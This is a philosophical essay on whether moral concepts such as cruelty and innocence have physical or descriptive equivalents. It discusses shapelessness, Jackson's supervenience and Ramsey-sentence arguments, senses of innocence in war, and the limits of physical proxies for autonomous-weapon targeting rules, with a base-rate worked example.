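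McDowell thought that shapelessness was a problem for expressivists. If people use "cruel" consistently, and cruel acts share no non-evaluative pattern, it looks as though people must be detecting cruelty itself. Blackburn replied in 1981 that human reactions may be shapeless too. Puns and pratfalls probably have little in common apart from making people laugh. An outsider with no sense of humour would be bad at predicting what people will find funny, but this hardly shows that people who laugh are detecting a special property. An expressivist should expect an outsider to have the same difficulty with moral words if people use them to express a reaction that the outsider doesn't share.

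Blackburn later gave a more exact example, which Roberts discusses. In it, some people despise fat people and say "fat" with a sneer. They may never sneer at Pavarotti, because they admire him too much for other reasons. The sneering word then applies to only some fat people, and nobody could list in advance all the qualities that might exempt someone. The speakers' attitude helps determine whom the word covers, even though their usage consists only of an ordinary description and a tone of voice.

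This seems to answer the disentangling argument as an argument for moral properties, but expressivists still have to explain mistakes. If "cruel" only expresses a reaction, and the reaction follows no pattern, it is unclear why one person's use of the word would be wrong rather than just unusual. Blackburn generally answers that applying moral standards is itself a moral activity, so that "bad people moralize badly, but need not be confused". On this view, someone who sees nothing cruel in reading out the love letter has made a moral mistake rather than a linguistic one, and those who call it a mistake are speaking from their own moral outlook. McDowell's side doubts that people could then be applying a concept rationally. Roberts thinks the matter is far from decided. The dispute makes little difference to whether there is a physical test for cruelty, because Blackburn's shapeless reactions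 would rule out such a test just as McDowell's shapeless properties would.

### Thin evaluations inside thick concepts

Elstein and Hurka (2009), in *From Thick to Thin*, grant that nobody can apply a thick concept such as courage without making some evaluations, but they deny that this makes thick concepts indivisible. They say the disentangling argument works against analyses in which the description alone determines what the concept applies to and the evaluation is added afterwards. The slur "Kraut" fits such an analysis, since it picks out Germans and condemns them for being German. But a thick concept might contain an evaluation that helps determine what it applies to.

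One way for this to happen is for the description to be incomplete. Suppose that one person thinks a just distribution of happiness is an equal one, and another thinks it should match what people deserve. If the description in "just" were complete, each of them would have a different concept and they could not really disagree about whether a particular distribution was just. Elstein and Hurka propose that "this is distributively just" means roughly:

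*This is good, and it has certain properties as a distribution (the concept does not specify which) that make any distribution with those properties good.*

The description partly determines what a moral term applies to. Helping a stranger may be generous, but it can't be distributively just, because it isn't a distribution. Deciding whether equality or desert makes a distribution just requires an evaluation, because the answer depends on which of them makes a distribution good.

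Their other method is to put a second evaluation inside the description. A person of integrity sticks to her goals despite temptation. But a man who resists the temptation to fight the rise of Nazism so that he can keep collecting beer mats does not show integrity, because the goal has to be a good one. An act of integrity is therefore a good act of sticking to a *good* goal. Similarly, the Spartans at Thermopylae were courageous because they accepted death for something more important, whereas a man who risks death rather than give a robber a nickel is foolhardy.

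Hilary Putnam used cruelty to argue that such analyses are impossible. Surgeons before anaesthesia caused terrible pain without being cruel, and somebody who debauches a young person to stop her fulfilling a great talent may be extremely cruel without causing any obvious pain. Elstein and Hurka reply that cruelty is causing something *bad*, either from a desire for it or with indifference to it. The surgeons felt neither, and wasting a great talent is bad whether or not it hurts. An outsider who did not know what was good or bad would get all these cases wrong, as McDowell predicted.

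Elstein and Hurka also argue that uncodifiability does not support their opponents' view. If no set of rules captures what is good, then no set of rules will capture courage either, because the definition of courage contains the word "good". An opponent might answer that the goodness in the definition of a term such as integrity is of a special kind, which only someone who already understands integrity can recognise. Elstein and Hurka find this hard to believe, since a person might then know that a goal was worth dying for and still have to ask whether it was worth sticking to.

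All this is good evidence that some thick concepts have parts. But one part is always a thin evaluation, so the reduction ends at "good" or "wrong" and never reaches anything physical. Elstein and Hurka believe that some property always marks out exactly the things a thick term covers, but they assume this as part of the traditional view they are defending and do not argue for it. Getting from their analyses to a physical description of courage would still require a physical description of what is good.

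### What the defenders of shapelessness still owe

Roberts asks what someone must believe to hold that a concept such as tact has no separable parts. She constructs one analysis of "tactful" after another and asks what would rule each one out, without trying to prove the view itself.

The simplest analysis is that a tactful act has certain non-evaluative features and is good because of them. The disentangling argument defeats this analysis if the features must be the same in every case. It does not defeat an analysis like Blackburn's, in which context determines whether the features matter, or one like Elstein and Hurka's, in which the concept leaves some of them open. Roberts then describes an analysis that accepts shapelessness, in which a tactful act is good because of features of a certain general sort, and these features have no shape from one case to the next. In her view, shapelessness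 is therefore necessary but not sufficient for irreducible thickness.

The defender must add that we evaluate an act when we call it tactful, even though we aren't calling it good. So an act could be tactful and not good in any way. For example, a doctor might be so tactful that his patient never finds out how ill he is, and it isn't obvious that the tact counts in the doctor's favour at all.

The defender also needs a radical form of holism. Interrupting people is normally tactless, but interrupting a colleague who is about to make an embarrassing blunder may be very tactful. Slipping out of a conversation can be tactful, and so can staying and drawing attention to oneself. According to Roberts, the defender has to say that no principle settles in advance which features make an act tactful, and that we can only judge this case by case.

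Roberts admits that if a tactful act need not be good or bad in any respect, defenders of this view must explain what makes "tactful" an evaluative word at all. She suggests that evaluative disputes may be ones that nobody can settle by decree. Parliament can decide that adulthood begins at eighteen, for example, but it cannot decide what is tactful. She also accepts that there is no conclusive argument for or against shapelessness.

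### Other words without a pattern

The main evidence for shapelessness is that moral terms seem to "outrun" other descriptions, as Kirchin puts it. Someone who has described any number of kind acts in non-evaluative language still cannot reliably tell from those descriptions alone whether the next act is kind. Shapelessness would explain this. But Väyrynen argues that many words outrun descriptions that don't use them, and that most of these words have nothing to do with value.

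One of his examples is "painful". We struggle to say what a burn, a cramp and a toothache have in common without using that word or a synonym. Biologists who study the structure of organisms have a similar difficulty. Disabling a gene sometimes makes no difference to how a structure develops, so there may be no single account of genes and molecules that fits every instance of that structure. Philosophers have had trouble defining even "horse" and "red". The simplest explanation of outrunning, then, is that we can rarely replace a word with a description built from other words.

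Väyrynen thinks this creates a dilemma for people who draw large conclusions from shapelessness. If shapelessness is common outside ethics, it is unclear why it should refute expressivism or naturalism in ethics when it has no such consequences elsewhere. If moral shapelessness is special, outrunning is no evidence for it, because outrunning happens everywhere.

Roberts has a partial answer. "Animal" may have no shape at the level of molecules, but all animals share the non-evaluative property of being animals. She thinks the property that unites cruel acts is wholly evaluative. Väyrynen replies that this assumes "cruel" is an evaluative term, which outrunning does not show. McDowell could make a bolder reply. He thinks even arithmetic depends on people's shared sense of how to go on, so he might welcome the conclusion that shapelessness is everywhere. But few of the others who rely on the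 thesis have accepted such a broad claim.

Väyrynen also gives a reason to think that some moral terms do have a shape. "Old" applies to redwoods and bumblebees of very different ages, but for each there is an age beyond which it counts as old. "Selfish" may work the same way. In a given context, it might apply to anyone who prefers some happiness for himself to a certain amount more for other people, and we can understand that condition without the word "selfish". This is plausible, but people disagree about where the threshold lies, and the disagreement looks like a moral one. The threshold is also an amount of happiness, which is a descriptive matter but not a physical one.

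Väyrynen's argument makes shapelessness less important for metaethics, but it doesn't make a physical test for moral terms any more likely. If even "painful" can't be defined by a physical description, we should hardly expect "cruel" to be. Someone could also reject shapelessness and still think that cruelty follows no physical pattern, because the pattern could be psychological. Perhaps all cruel people want others to suffer or don't care whether they do. But the same indifference can lead to physically different acts, such as kicking someone, making a joke or leaving a letter unanswered.

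Kirchin agrees with McDowell in rejecting the division of thick concepts into parts, but concludes that the argument from shapelessness "does not quite work". If there were only 20,005 ways of being kind, someone could list them all, so shapelessness requires infinitely many, and no investigation could confirm that. Real anthropologists are not much help either, because they learn a community's concepts by imagining what it is like to belong to it, and so stop being outsiders in McDowell's sense. Kirchin thinks we can say only that moral concepts could be shapeless. Opponents of shapelessness can fairly reply that moral concepts could also have a shape, but they have not yet stated one for kindness or cruelty that withstands counterexamples.

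## The view that moral terms can in principle be given physical descriptions

In *From Metaphysics to Ethics* (1998), Frank Jackson argued that every moral term has an exact equivalent in descriptive language, whether or not anybody ever finds it. He did not state the equivalent of "right" or "cruel", and his argument does not require him to. The argument starts from supervenience, which most opponents of reduction accept, and Jackson thinks that accepting it commits them to reduction.

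### From supervenience to a description

The argument is easiest to follow for acts and the word "right", as Suikkanen presents it in *Non-Naturalism*. Imagine collecting every possible right act, including those that nobody will ever perform. For each one, write a complete description in non-moral terms, covering the act itself and its relations to everything else in its world. Call these descriptions D₁, D₂, D₃ and so on, and join them with "or" to make one enormous description, D:

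D = D₁ or D₂ or D₃ or …

Every right act fits D, because its own description is on the list. Everything that fits D is also right. An act that fits D must fit at least one description on the list, perhaps D₂, and so it is exactly like some right act in every non-moral respect. If it were not right, two acts would differ morally without differing in any other way, which supervenience rules out. Therefore:

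□∀x (x is right ↔ x is D)

In words, it is necessarily true of every act that it is right if and only if it fits D.

Jackson then adds the premise that predicates which apply to the same things in every possible circumstance pick out the same property. It follows that being right is the same property as being D. Since D contains only descriptive words, rightness is a descriptive property. The same procedure works for "cruel", "unjust" or "innocent", with a different list each time.

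Jackson's own version compares whole worlds instead of single acts. Brandom (2006) quotes it in *Jackson—Week 6*, his notes for a seminar on the book. Jackson takes a sentence that contains moral words, joins complete descriptions of all the worlds in which it is true, and then says that the same reasoning applies to predicates. Williamson (2001), in *Ethics, supervenience and Ramsey sentences*, objects that the supervenience claim Jackson cites is too weak to support the step to predicates. In an imagined, perfectly symmetrical world, two acts are mirror images of each other, but one is right and the other wrong. Any world just like it might also contain one right act and one wrong one, so the case is consistent with a supervenience claim about whole worlds. Yet no non-moral description separates the right act from the wrong one. To exclude such cases, Jackson needs the stronger principle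 that single acts which match in every non-moral respect also match morally. Williamson considers the stronger principles more dubious, though the symmetrical world is hard to believe in.

A non-naturalist can reject supervenience. In *Moral supervenience*, Hattiangadi (2018) argues that non-naturalists should doubt it, because even if utilitarianism is true and a trolley driver is permitted to kill one person to save five, we can conceive of a naturally identical world in which he is not. Most people would find this hard to accept, since they would want to know what made the moral difference between the two worlds.

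It is also hard to say which words D should include. Brandom considers the statement "She believes that killing is wrong, and her belief is true." This seems to describe a person and her belief, but it implies that killing is wrong, so if we count it as descriptive, the reduction of ethics is trivially easy. Jackson avoids this by admitting only words that nobody would suspect of being evaluative, but it is then unclear whether everything moral supervenes on what the remaining words can express.

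### Three sides and three angles

Suppose that a description D necessarily covers all the right acts and no others. Whether rightness *is* the property of being D then depends on Jackson's premise that properties are identical if whatever has one must have the other. Philosophers usually test this premise with triangles. A closed figure with straight sides is triangular if it has three angles and trilateral if it has three sides, and any such figure with one of these properties must have the other. Many of Jackson's critics think these are obviously two properties, since a side is not an angle.

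Jackson and his defender Bart Streumer reply that there is one property, which we can describe in two ways. They worry that we would otherwise have to believe in absurdly many properties, since anyone can invent endlessly many predicates that necessarily apply to all and only triangles, such as "triangular and either red or not red". The critics can answer that some of these predicates pick out a new property and others don't, but then they need a way to tell which ones do.

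Suikkanen thinks that trading intuitions about examples has reached a stalemate, so he turns to Leibniz's law. If X and Y are one thing, whatever is true of X is true of Y. A machine might run a pin round the edge of a wooden shape, count the corners and ring a bell if there are three. The bell seems to ring because the shape has three angles, not because it has three sides. If so, something is true of triangularity that is not true of trilaterality, and they are two properties. Jackson could answer that the bell rings because of the figure's shape, and that "three angles" and "three sides" are two names for the same cause. Leibniz's law therefore can't settle whether there are one or two properties here until we know what can be true of a property.

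Philosophers who think there is nothing more to a property than which things have it in each possible world should accept Jackson's premise, since "right" and "D" cover the same acts in every world. But that view of properties is controversial, and few non-naturalists hold it. Suikkanen concludes that Jackson's argument by itself puts no additional pressure on non-naturalism. This seems correct, because someone who already believed that rightness was something more than the facts in D would have no reason to stop believing it on learning that the two always go together.

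Expressivists can also construct a list like D. Suikkanen describes Allan Gibbard's version, in which a person has decided what to do in every situation she could face: act A₁ in circumstances C₁, A₂ in C₂, and so on. What she thinks she ought to do then always coincides with being A₁ in C₁, or A₂ in C₂, and so on. Gibbard treats these as one property for the same reason as Jackson, although he thinks that moral judgements express plans.

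### The learnability argument

This does not imply that the acts on the list share a pattern. *Naturalism and Normativity* notes that Jackson accepts this and quotes his remark that "ethical language may be needed in practice".

Jackson, with Philip Pettit and Michael Smith, offered a separate argument that there must be a pattern. Their chapter *Ethical Particularism and Patterns* (2000) begins with the way people revise their judgements. We hear that someone broke a promise and think she acted wrongly. We learn that she had to break it to save a life, and decide that she was right. Then we learn that many more people died as a result, and return to our original view. Each new piece of descriptive information changes the verdict.

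The argument concerns how people learn to apply moral terms. A child hears the word "wrong" applied to a limited number of acts, and later applies it correctly to acts that are new to her. She cannot have memorised the new cases, so Jackson, Pettit and Smith conclude that she must have learned to recognise something that the old and new cases share, even if she can't say what it is.

Tsu (2012), in *Shapelessness and predication supervenience*, sets out the argument and defends shapelessness against it. He starts with Wittgenstein's example of games, which resemble each other in various ways but have no single feature in common. Jackson and his colleagues reply that games still share a disjunctive feature. If some games have F₁, others F₂ and the rest F₃, then all of them have F₁-or-F₂-or-F₃. Tsu accepts that this reply has substance, because a short list of features could help somebody recognise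 a game she had never seen, whereas it would be trivial to say that all games share the feature of being chess or tennis or poker, and so on for every game.

Tsu replies that people can learn a word without finding a feature that all its instances share. In experiments, Eleanor Rosch found that people identify a robin as a bird faster than they identify a penguin as one. This suggests that they learn the features of typical birds and compare other animals to them. John Horty explains the same ability by defaults. Someone who hears that Tweety is a bird infers that Tweety flies, and withdraws the inference on learning that Tweety is a penguin. Tsu also borrows Jay Garfield's objection that a pattern simple enough for a child to learn should be simple enough for a philosopher to state, and nobody has stated one for "game".

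These replies show that learners need not find a feature common to all the cases, but they are weaker as a defence of shapelessness. "Close enough to a robin" is a pattern if there is a fixed way of measuring closeness. So is "flies, unless it is a penguin, an ostrich or a chick", if the list of exceptions is finite. Garfield's objection isn't decisive either, because people recognise their friends' faces without being able to state what they recognise. Robins and penguins do share a common ancestry, though no child learns the word "bird" by noticing it. How people learn a word is therefore poor evidence either way about what its instances share.

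A better reply accepts that learners pick up a pattern but denies that it has to be a descriptive one. Perhaps a child learns to recognise just the cruelty in cruel acts. Tsu develops a version of this reply from McDowell, on which the similarity between the acts depends on how people respond to them. In his example, a grown man puts on a colourful costume and dances for his elderly parents, and Chinese onlookers regard this as filial piety. A foreigner could watch several such performances and notice everything they had in common without understanding why anyone called them pious. He would be no better prepared to recognise the next case, which might be a son turning down a job abroad. He lacks an understanding of what children owe their parents, and more details about the dance will not give him one.

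Jackson, Pettit and Smith anticipated this reply. They say that predicates apply "because of how things are", and that we hold one another to this in moral argument. For instance, people who oppose contraception because it is unnatural have to explain why they don't object to spectacles. If wrong acts had nothing descriptive in common, we would be consistently applying one word to a random collection of acts. Tsu answers that jadeite and nephrite are different minerals, yet people have no difficulty in calling both "jade". The example does not quite fit, since "jadeite or nephrite" is itself a good, short description. But Tsu's more general point is that similarity depends on the measure. A carver may find the two stones alike even if a chemist does not. Similarly, cruel acts may resemble each other only by a measure that someone would use if she already cared about other people's suffering.

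Learning the word "cruel" changes a child's brain in some finite way, and that brain then sorts new cases. The learnability argument therefore seems to show that there is some physical account of which acts she will *call* cruel. But this is not yet an account of which acts *are* cruel, because she and everyone who taught her can make mistakes.

### Defining moral terms together

Attempts to find descriptive equivalents for moral terms one at a time tend to be circular. For example, an innocent person is one who is not responsible for the offence, a responsible person is one whom it would be just to blame, and it is unjust to punish the innocent. Jackson's solution is to define all the moral terms at once by their places in a single theory.

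In *Moral Functionalism*, Jackson and Pettit (2023) take that theory to be folk morality, the body of moral opinion that ordinary people share. Its input clauses go from non-moral facts to moral ones, as in "killing is typically wrong". Internal role clauses connect moral terms with each other; for example, what is best is always permissible. Output clauses connect moral beliefs with behaviour. For example, people who come to believe that they ought not to eat meat tend to become vegetarians.

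Jackson and Pettit's main evidence is the way philosophers argue. Critics of utilitarianism say that it would sometimes permit punishing people known to be innocent, that it implausibly requires everyone always to do what is best, and that nobody could live up to it. The first objection concerns an input clause, the second an internal role clause, and the third an output clause. Jackson and Pettit think that if utilitarians could answer every objection of these kinds, the debate would be over, because nothing else gives the word "right" its meaning.

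A toy theory of three terms shows how the definitions work. Suppose that people hold the following opinions about one particular stabbing:

1. Anyone who stabbed the victim deliberately and without being forced to is *responsible*.
2. A person is *innocent* if and only if he or she is not *responsible*.
3. Punishing an *innocent* person for the stabbing is *unjust*.
4. People who believe that a punishment is *unjust* tend to object to it.

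Now replace the moral words with the variables X, Y and Z, and say that some properties fit the gaps. The result is a Ramsey sentence, after the philosopher Frank Ramsey:

∃X ∃Y ∃Z [ ∀p (Sp → Xp) & ∀p (Yp ↔ not-Xp) & ∀a ∀p ((Pap & Yp) → Za) & O(Z) ]

Here "∃" means "there is", "Sp" means that person p stabbed the victim deliberately and without being forced, "Pap" means that act a punishes p for the stabbing, and "O(Z)" means that people who believe a punishment has Z tend to object to it. In words, there are three properties, X, Y and Z, such that everyone who stabbed the victim deliberately and without being forced has X, people have Y exactly when they lack X, any act that punishes someone with Y for the stabbing has Z, and people tend to object to punishments they believe have Z.

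If we abbreviate everything in the square brackets as T(X, Y, Z), the definition of innocence is:

p is innocent if and only if ∃X ∃Y ∃Z [ Yp & T(X, Y, Z) ]

So to be innocent is to have the property that fills the second place in the theory. This definition explains "innocent" without using any moral words, so it is no longer circular. Jackson and Pettit regard such a definition as a genuine reduction, and it would explain why the moral supervenes on the non-moral. The full theory would have many more clauses and terms, but the method would be the same.

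### More than one way to fill the roles

The phrase "*the* property that fills the second place" is correct only if a single property fills it, but more than one can. In the toy theory, X is most naturally having stabbed the victim deliberately and without being forced, and Y is not having done so. But all four clauses are also true if X is having been in the room, Y is not having been in the room, and Z is being a punishment of someone who was not there, since the attacker was in the room and people object to punishing somebody who wasn't. A bystander who tried to stop the attack is innocent by the first set of properties and responsible by the second. The definitions therefore make him both, which contradicts clause 2.

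Williamson's objection to Jackson's full theory is that if folk morality is undemanding enough for us to be sure that some set of properties satisfies it, several sets may do so. We could add clauses until only one set was left, but each new clause increases the risk that no set satisfies the theory. If none did, Jackson and Pettit would accept properties that come close enough, as physicists kept the word "atom" after discovering that atoms can be split.

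Michael Smith described a more specific version of the problem in *The Moral Problem* (1994), using colours. Most of what everyone knows about red either mentions other colours (red is more like orange than like green) or uses the word "red" again (red things look red in daylight). If we replace every colour word with a variable, the description of red is much like that of yellow, so the two could swap places without making anything false. Smith called this the permutation problem and suspected that moral terms have it too.

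The toy theory has the problem if we remove clauses 1 and 4. Only two claims then remain: the innocent are those who are not responsible, and punishing them is unjust. These would be just as true if "innocent" stood for having stabbed the victim, "responsible" for not having done so, and "unjust" for the punishment of attackers. Clause 1 prevents this swap because it ties responsibility to something non-moral, and clause 4 prevents it because people don't usually object to punishing attackers.

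Moral terms are probably better off than colour terms in this respect, since folk morality contains many opinions about killing, lying and suffering. But most of these hold only "typically", and when we spell out the exceptions we tend to use moral words again. For example, killing is wrong unless it is *justified*, or unless the victim had *forfeited* his protection. In a Ramsey sentence those words also become variables, so the theory constrains the meaning of moral terms less than it seemed to.

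### Which theory?

Actual folk morality contains contradictions and prejudices, so Jackson and Pettit define moral terms by *mature* folk morality, the theory people would end up with after enough debate and reflection. This also gives Jackson an answer to Moore. It can be an open question whether maximising happiness is right, even if the answer follows from what "right" means, because nobody has finished working out the theory. *Analytical Descriptivism Revisited* (2002) quotes Jackson's comparison with a long sum, whose answer we can sensibly doubt because somebody may have added it up wrongly.

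Yablo points out in *Red, Bitter, Best* that morality could develop badly. Later generations might rely on tendentious analogies or give in to self-interest, and we would then have no reason to defer to them. We should defer only to people who had developed moral theory carefully and reasonably. But "reasonable" is an evaluative word. If Jackson defines it by the same method, it stands for whatever fills the reasonableness role in the theory we would reach by developing our present views in the most reasonable way. We would already have to know what is reasonable to use that definition.

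Yablo also doubts that the question would ever be settled. Even if everyone agreed on a mature theory, a dissident might later argue that we had all been wrong about what was right. Jackson's account seems to imply that she is misusing the word "right", whereas we would normally think that she meant the same as everyone else and might have a point. Brandom objects that Jackson assumes everything a competent person knows about morality can take the form of a theory. If knowing what tact is consists partly in a skill that nobody can put into words, the Ramsey sentence will leave that skill out.

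Jackson and Pettit are themselves unsure whether there will be a single mature theory. There may be several, which agree on a great deal but give moral words slightly different meanings. Smith (2024), in *Rethinking the Moral Problem*, also now allows that ordinary moral thinking may be more diverse than he thought thirty years earlier.

### Reforming definitions and several reductions

Someone who doubts that ordinary usage contains a single theory can still propose a definition as an improvement. Peter Railton did this in "Moral Realism" (1986), calling his proposals reforming definitions. A reforming definition can depart from what people already mean by a word, but it has to preserve enough of what they use the word for that they could reasonably adopt it. It should also pick out something that helps to explain events.

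Railton begins with what is good for a particular person, which is roughly what she would want for herself if she knew all the facts and reasoned without mistakes. An act or institution is then morally right, roughly, if a fully informed and rational person who counted everyone's interests equally would approve of it as a way of achieving the most good overall.

Moore's question does not refute a definition of this kind, because Railton isn't claiming that the words are synonyms and so can admit that the question is open. But a reforming definition is more than a stipulation like the mine designer's weight threshold. If an engineer offered "has no rifle-shaped object in view" as a reforming definition of "innocent", people could reject it because it would no longer do what they need the word for, such as protecting a farmer carrying a spade. How much of a word's old use must survive is partly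 an evaluative question, and reformers could disagree about it.

Luke Muehlhauser accepts that people can define moral terms in different ways. His blog post *Pluralistic Moral Reductionism* compares moral disputes to the old question of whether a falling tree makes a sound if nobody hears it. It does if "sound" means vibrations in the air, but not if it means an experience, and the speakers have nothing left to argue about once they say which they mean. Similarly, the neuroscientist Sam Harris uses "better" to mean what tends to maximise the well-being of conscious creatures, and we can investigate whether a welfare state is better than a theocracy in that sense. Railton's definition raises a different factual question. The theologian William Lane Craig defines "ought" by the approval of a just and loving God, and Muehlhauser, an atheist, thinks this definition refers to nothing.

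This is a sensible way to prevent confusion, but it dismisses some disagreements too easily. *Moral Functionalism, Quasi-Relativism, and the Plan* takes an example from Ramsey, in which one man says he went to Grantchester and another replies, "No, I didn't." They are not disagreeing, because each is talking about himself. If Harris and Craig mean different things by "ought", their dispute about giving half their income to charity is similar, though they would surely think they disagreed about what to do. Yablo says that in moral arguments, "you must mean something different by 'right'" is a diagnosis of the very last resort. We need to decide together how to act, and we don't let people opt out by redefining a word.

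Muehlhauser accepts that stipulation is not enough for a person who wants to do what is right but can't say what she means by "right". He thinks she means something that is far too complicated for her to state and that she cannot discover by introspection. He hopes cognitive science will eventually work it out. If he is correct, her word has a descriptive equivalent, and every short definition anyone has proposed for it is wrong.

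### From a description to a usable definition

Jackson's list has the same drawback on a far larger scale. He concedes the list may be infinite and there may be no procedure for generating its entries. Brandom thinks even this understates the problem. If particles can occupy any position in continuous space, there are more possible worlds than whole numbers, so numbering the descriptions D₁, D₂, D₃ would leave most of them out. The universe also doesn't contain enough particles to write them down.

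The list's length is not the only difficulty, since an infinite collection can have a short definition, as the even numbers do. To make the list, someone would have to collect all the right acts and describe each one. Anyone who could do this would already know which acts were right and would not need the list. The argument from supervenience therefore shows that a description exists but does not help anyone find it. A Ramsey sentence would be much more useful because it is finite, but nobody has yet written one for a mature morality.

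A descriptive definition would also not be a physical one. Even the toy theory contains the words "deliberately" and "believe", and the full descriptions on Jackson's list would mention intentions, promises and laws. To reach a physical description, we need the further claim that minds and societies supervene on physical facts. Jackson and Pettit themselves point out that the supervenience of the mental on the physical is far more contentious than that of the moral on the non-moral. Many philosophers who accept that the mental supervenes on the physical think this is only contingently true. If so, a physical description might cover the innocent in our world but not in every possible one.

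Someone who accepts the further claim can repeat Jackson's argument with complete physical descriptions on the list. The conclusion would then be that some physical description fits all innocent people and nobody else. But that description would need a very rich physical vocabulary. Brandom imagines a language in which one can say only whether a thing has a mass of at least one gram, and morality obviously does not supervene on what that language can express. A target profile has a larger vocabulary, but still one too small to distinguish the two weapons thieves, who might differ physically only in their brains or in a conversation that one of them had the week before.

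## Innocence in war and the physical rules proposed in its place

Whether a physical description could pick out the innocent depends on what "innocent" means, and people who write about war use the word in at least three senses. It can mean people who are not harming anybody, people who have done nothing to make themselves liable to attack, or, in law, roughly the people an army may not target. Only the first sense comes close to something a sensor could detect.

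### Harmless, not liable, or protected by law

In 1956 Elizabeth Anscombe opposed Oxford University's plan to give an honorary degree to Harry Truman, who had ordered the atomic bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Her pamphlet *Mr Truman's Degree* called the bombing murder because it killed innocent people as a means to victory. By "innocent" she meant "not harming", regardless of personal guilt. Soldiers who are fighting, including conscripts who hate the war, are harming people, so the enemy may attack them, but they become innocent when they surrender. A shopkeeper is innocent by this definition even if he cheers the war on.

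Thomas Nagel took a similar view in *War and Massacre* (1972), which defines the innocent as those who are "currently harmless". He accepted that soldiers may therefore kill some people who do not deserve to die and must spare others who perhaps do. He also thought that people who only meet soldiers' needs as human beings do not add to the threat. So the enemy may attack a worker who makes shells but not a farmer who grows the army's food, even though the army needs both to fight.

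This sense of innocence is the closest to a physical description, because harming people in war mostly means doing things to their bodies. A sensor can detect a muzzle flash without any information about who started the war. But a soldier asleep in his barracks is not harming anyone, and most people who accept this view think the enemy is permitted to attack him because he will fight tomorrow. The farmer and the shell-maker differ in what their products are for, which is not a physical difference in the narrow sense either. Anscombe herself wrote in *War and Murder* (1961) that people are not innocent if they are engaged in something objectively unjust, so her criterion includes a moral judgement.

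Jeff McMahan denies that causing harm makes someone a legitimate target. A police officer who shoots at a gunman murdering people in a shop is trying to harm him, but this does not give the gunman a right to kill her. In *Killing in War* (2009), McMahan argues that soldiers who defend their country against an unjust invasion are in the officer's position, since they have done nothing to lose their right not to be killed. On his view, people are liable to attack, meaning that an attack would not wrong them, if they are morally responsible for an unjust threat. He defines the innocent as those who are not liable.

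On McMahan's account, some civilians may not be innocent. In 1954 executives of the United Fruit Company helped persuade the US government to overthrow the elected government of Guatemala, which had taken over some of the company's unused land. McMahan thinks the executives could have been liable to attack if an attack would have prevented the coup, even if none of them carried a weapon. His sense of innocence is the furthest from a physical description, because two armies can fire identical rifles from identical positions when only one of them has a just cause.

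The law on who may be attacked in war ignores whether either side's cause is just. As Article 36 explains in a policy note on the targeting of people, an army may attack members of the enemy's armed forces, and members of an organised armed group whose continuing function is to fight. Everyone else is a civilian and may be attacked only while taking a direct part in hostilities. The law also protects soldiers who are wounded, sick or shipwrecked, or who clearly surrender. An attacker who is unsure whether someone is protected must presume that they are. McMahan accepts that the law should treat both armies alike, since each will claim that its cause is just.

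"Direct part" also needs explaining. Under guidance the ICRC published in 2009, it depends on whether an act is likely to do enough harm, whether it does so directly, and whether it is designed to help one side at the other's expense. The first two criteria resemble Nagel's test, and the third distinguishes the two weapons thieves.

The three senses give different answers in fairly ordinary cases:

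| Person | Currently harmless? | Not liable, on McMahan's view? | Protected by law? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soldier firing at unjust invaders | No | Yes | No |
| Invading soldier who has surrendered | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Director who lobbied for an unjust invasion | Arguably | Perhaps not | Yes |
| Civilian driving shells to the front line | No | Depends on the cause | No, while driving them |

A programmer would have to choose one of these columns before looking for a physical sign of innocence.

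### A rule about bipeds

Miller (2025), in *Robots, institutional roles and joint action*, argues that robots can respond to physical features of their surroundings but cannot recognise moral properties such as innocence. In his view, moral concepts and properties do not reduce to physical ones, by which he means features that a device can both detect and quantify. He concludes that the best anyone can do is program the robot with a physical proxy for the moral rule. In place of "Do not intentionally kill morally innocent human beings", the robot might have a rule against firing at any biped that is not carrying a weapon or is not wearing a certain uniform. Miller has argued along these lines since his book *Shooting to Kill* (2016).

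Such a robot could fire only at bipeds that were armed and in uniform. It would not shoot a guerrilla in jeans, but it would shoot a soldier who had put his hands up with his rifle still slung across his back. It would also shoot an army medic with a pistol, even though the law protects medics and allows them to carry light weapons to defend themselves and their patients. In an article on autonomous weapons, Miller (2025) mentions a stricter rule of shooting only at armed bipeds in light-blue uniforms who are not close to other bipeds. This would reduce the danger to bystanders, but not to the surrendering soldier.

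Neither rule has much to do with moral innocence in McMahan's sense, because a uniform does not show whether its wearer is fighting for a just cause. At best, the rules approximate legal combatant status. Miller uses "morally innocent" people and "innocent civilians" interchangeably, but his examples are about civilians.

He thinks that the search for proxies of this kind faces five obstacles, which are arguably insurmountable:

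1. *Unreliable correlation.* The physical signs may not go together with innocence, especially when the enemy is hiding.
2. *Discretionary judgement.* Soldiers often have to weigh competing moral considerations when no clear rule settles the matter, or when they ought to depart from the rule.
3. *Interdependence.* Moral principles depend on each other, so no single principle has a proxy of its own.
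4. *Outside considerations.* A rule written for one battle can be overridden by what is happening elsewhere in the war.
5. *Generality.* Moral principles apply in very different settings and need adjusting to each of them.

### Signs that people can change

Miller accepts that in a conventional war, where soldiers wear uniforms as the law requires, the correlation between physical features and innocence may well be high. This is because soldiers who obey the law visibly identify themselves to their enemies, which benefits civilians. Terrorists and spies, by contrast, can change their clothes and leave their weapons at home, and they may do so because they know which signs the other side relies on. Miller also thinks there are too few of them for a computer to find a dependable pattern in their past behaviour.

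The signs can also make a civilian look like a combatant. Sparrow (2016) points out in *Robots and respect* that men in many current war zones carry weapons as a matter of honour. Somebody with a rifle may be a farmer who would be ashamed to go out without one.

Miller adds that where a correlation depends on a convention, such as wearing uniforms or driving on the left, everyone already knows about it, so artificial intelligence is not needed to discover it. This is true, but it is a weak objection to a weapon that relies on such a convention, because the weapon can use the convention without discovering it, as a driverless car does when it keeps to the correct side of the road.

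A more general difficulty is that even a good test makes many mistakes when the people it is looking for are rare. Suppose that 10,000 people live in a district and 2 per cent of them are combatants. A device tests all of them, and gives the right answer for 95 per cent of the combatants and 95 per cent of the civilians:

| | Combatants | Civilians | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged as combatants | 190 | 490 | 680 |
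| Not flagged | 10 | 9,310 | 9,320 |
| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

Of the 680 people flagged, 490 are civilians, which is 72 per cent. The device misses only ten combatants, but 5 per cent of a very large group is more than 95 per cent of a small one. If *p* is the share of combatants in the population, *s* the share of combatants whom the test gets right and *t* the share of civilians whom it gets right, the proportion of flagged people who really are combatants is:

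*ps* / (*ps* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *t*))

Combatants therefore make up 0.019 / (0.019 + 0.049), or about 28 per cent, of the people flagged. To raise that share to half, the test would have to correctly classify about 98 per cent of civilians. To raise it to 95 per cent, the test would have to correctly classify about 99.9 per cent of them.

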